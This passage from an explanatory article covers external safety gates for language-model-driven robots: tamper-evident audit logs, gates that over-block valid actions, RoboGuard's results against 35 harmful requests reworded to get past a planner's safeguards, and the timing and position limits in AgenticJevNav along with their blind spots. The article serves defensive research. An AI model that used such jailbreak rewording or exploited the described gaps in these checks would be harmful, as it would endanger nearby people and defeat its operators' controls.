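| Timing | When the model proposed the action, when the gate decided, and the latest time at which a block would have worked |
| Audit trace | Software and mission versions, and the reason for the decision |

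The evidence about the state helps investigators tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on faulty sensor readings. The timing shows whether a block came early enough. If a gate blocks 95 of 100 invalid actions but five of those blocks come after the robot has started to move, it prevents only 90.

Or also recommends measuring how often a gate interrupts valid actions. The exact-match gate for the excavator refused 24 of 120 legitimate requests (20%). Such a gate could score perfectly in a security test and still be useless in practice, and operators might be tempted to switch it off.

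An attacker or a careless employee could change the records. AuthGuard-R therefore includes a digital fingerprint of the previous record in each new one, so a changed record no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Someone could still replace the whole log, so Chepuri and Srivastava also store a signed fingerprint of the latest record elsewhere. The records can reveal patients' locations or show private rooms, so the operator has to restrict who can read them.

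### Tests on real robots

The published tests of AuthGuard-R and the excavator gateway did not use physical machines, but *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a related safety gate, RoboGuard, on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot. RoboGuard uses a second language model, which never sees the user's request, to turn the robot's map and general rules, such as not harming people, into exact constraints. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against those constraints.

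In one test, someone asked the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

The RoboGuard test used 35 harmful requests, reworded to get past the planner's own safeguards. Without RoboGuard, the planner produced unsafe plans for all 35. With it, the robot carried out none of them, and all ten harmless tasks still worked. The 35 requests were five versions each of seven behaviours, so they are weaker evidence than 35 unrelated requests. In a larger set of simulated tests, 2.3% of such requests got through, or 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal data.

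These results are good evidence that a separate gate can block dangerous plans on a real robot. But RoboGuard checks plans against safety rules, not against a signed mission, so it could still let the hospital robot deliver to Station 103. It also needs an accurate map, since it can't protect a person the map doesn't show.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticJevNav*, come closer to staged authority. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct a four-legged robot that searched for objects indoors. The model looked at a camera picture and proposed one turn or a forward movement of at most 2 m. Local software then carried out the movement under these limits:

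- It could use each decision only once, and only if the goal had not changed.
- The robot had to be within 0.8 m and 35 degrees of where it had taken the picture.
- The decision lapsed 8 seconds after the software had requested its release.
- Each movement could last at most 90 seconds, and each motor command lapsed after half a second.

The 8-second limit starts only after the model has answered, so it does not limit the age of the picture. A person could step in front of the robot while the model is still working, and the position check would not detect this because the robot has not moved. A separate camera check can stop forward movement, but it does not measure distances.

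The robot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials. It collided with something in two trials and went to the wrong object in two others. Four trials ran out of time, and one failed because of a fault in the visual monitor. Even a movement of 2 m or less can end in a collision, and the limits can't detect when the robot has chosen the wrong object.

In one successful trial, the researchers changed the goal from a chair to a suitcase after 22.7 seconds, and the robot went to the suitcase. As the trial was ending, the software rejected an outdated answer from the model. This shows that the check can work on a real robot, but it happened only once, and the researchers ran no physical trials without the check. To measure its effect, they could change the goal while the model is computing, in equal numbers of trials with and without the check, and count how often the robot moves towards the old goal.
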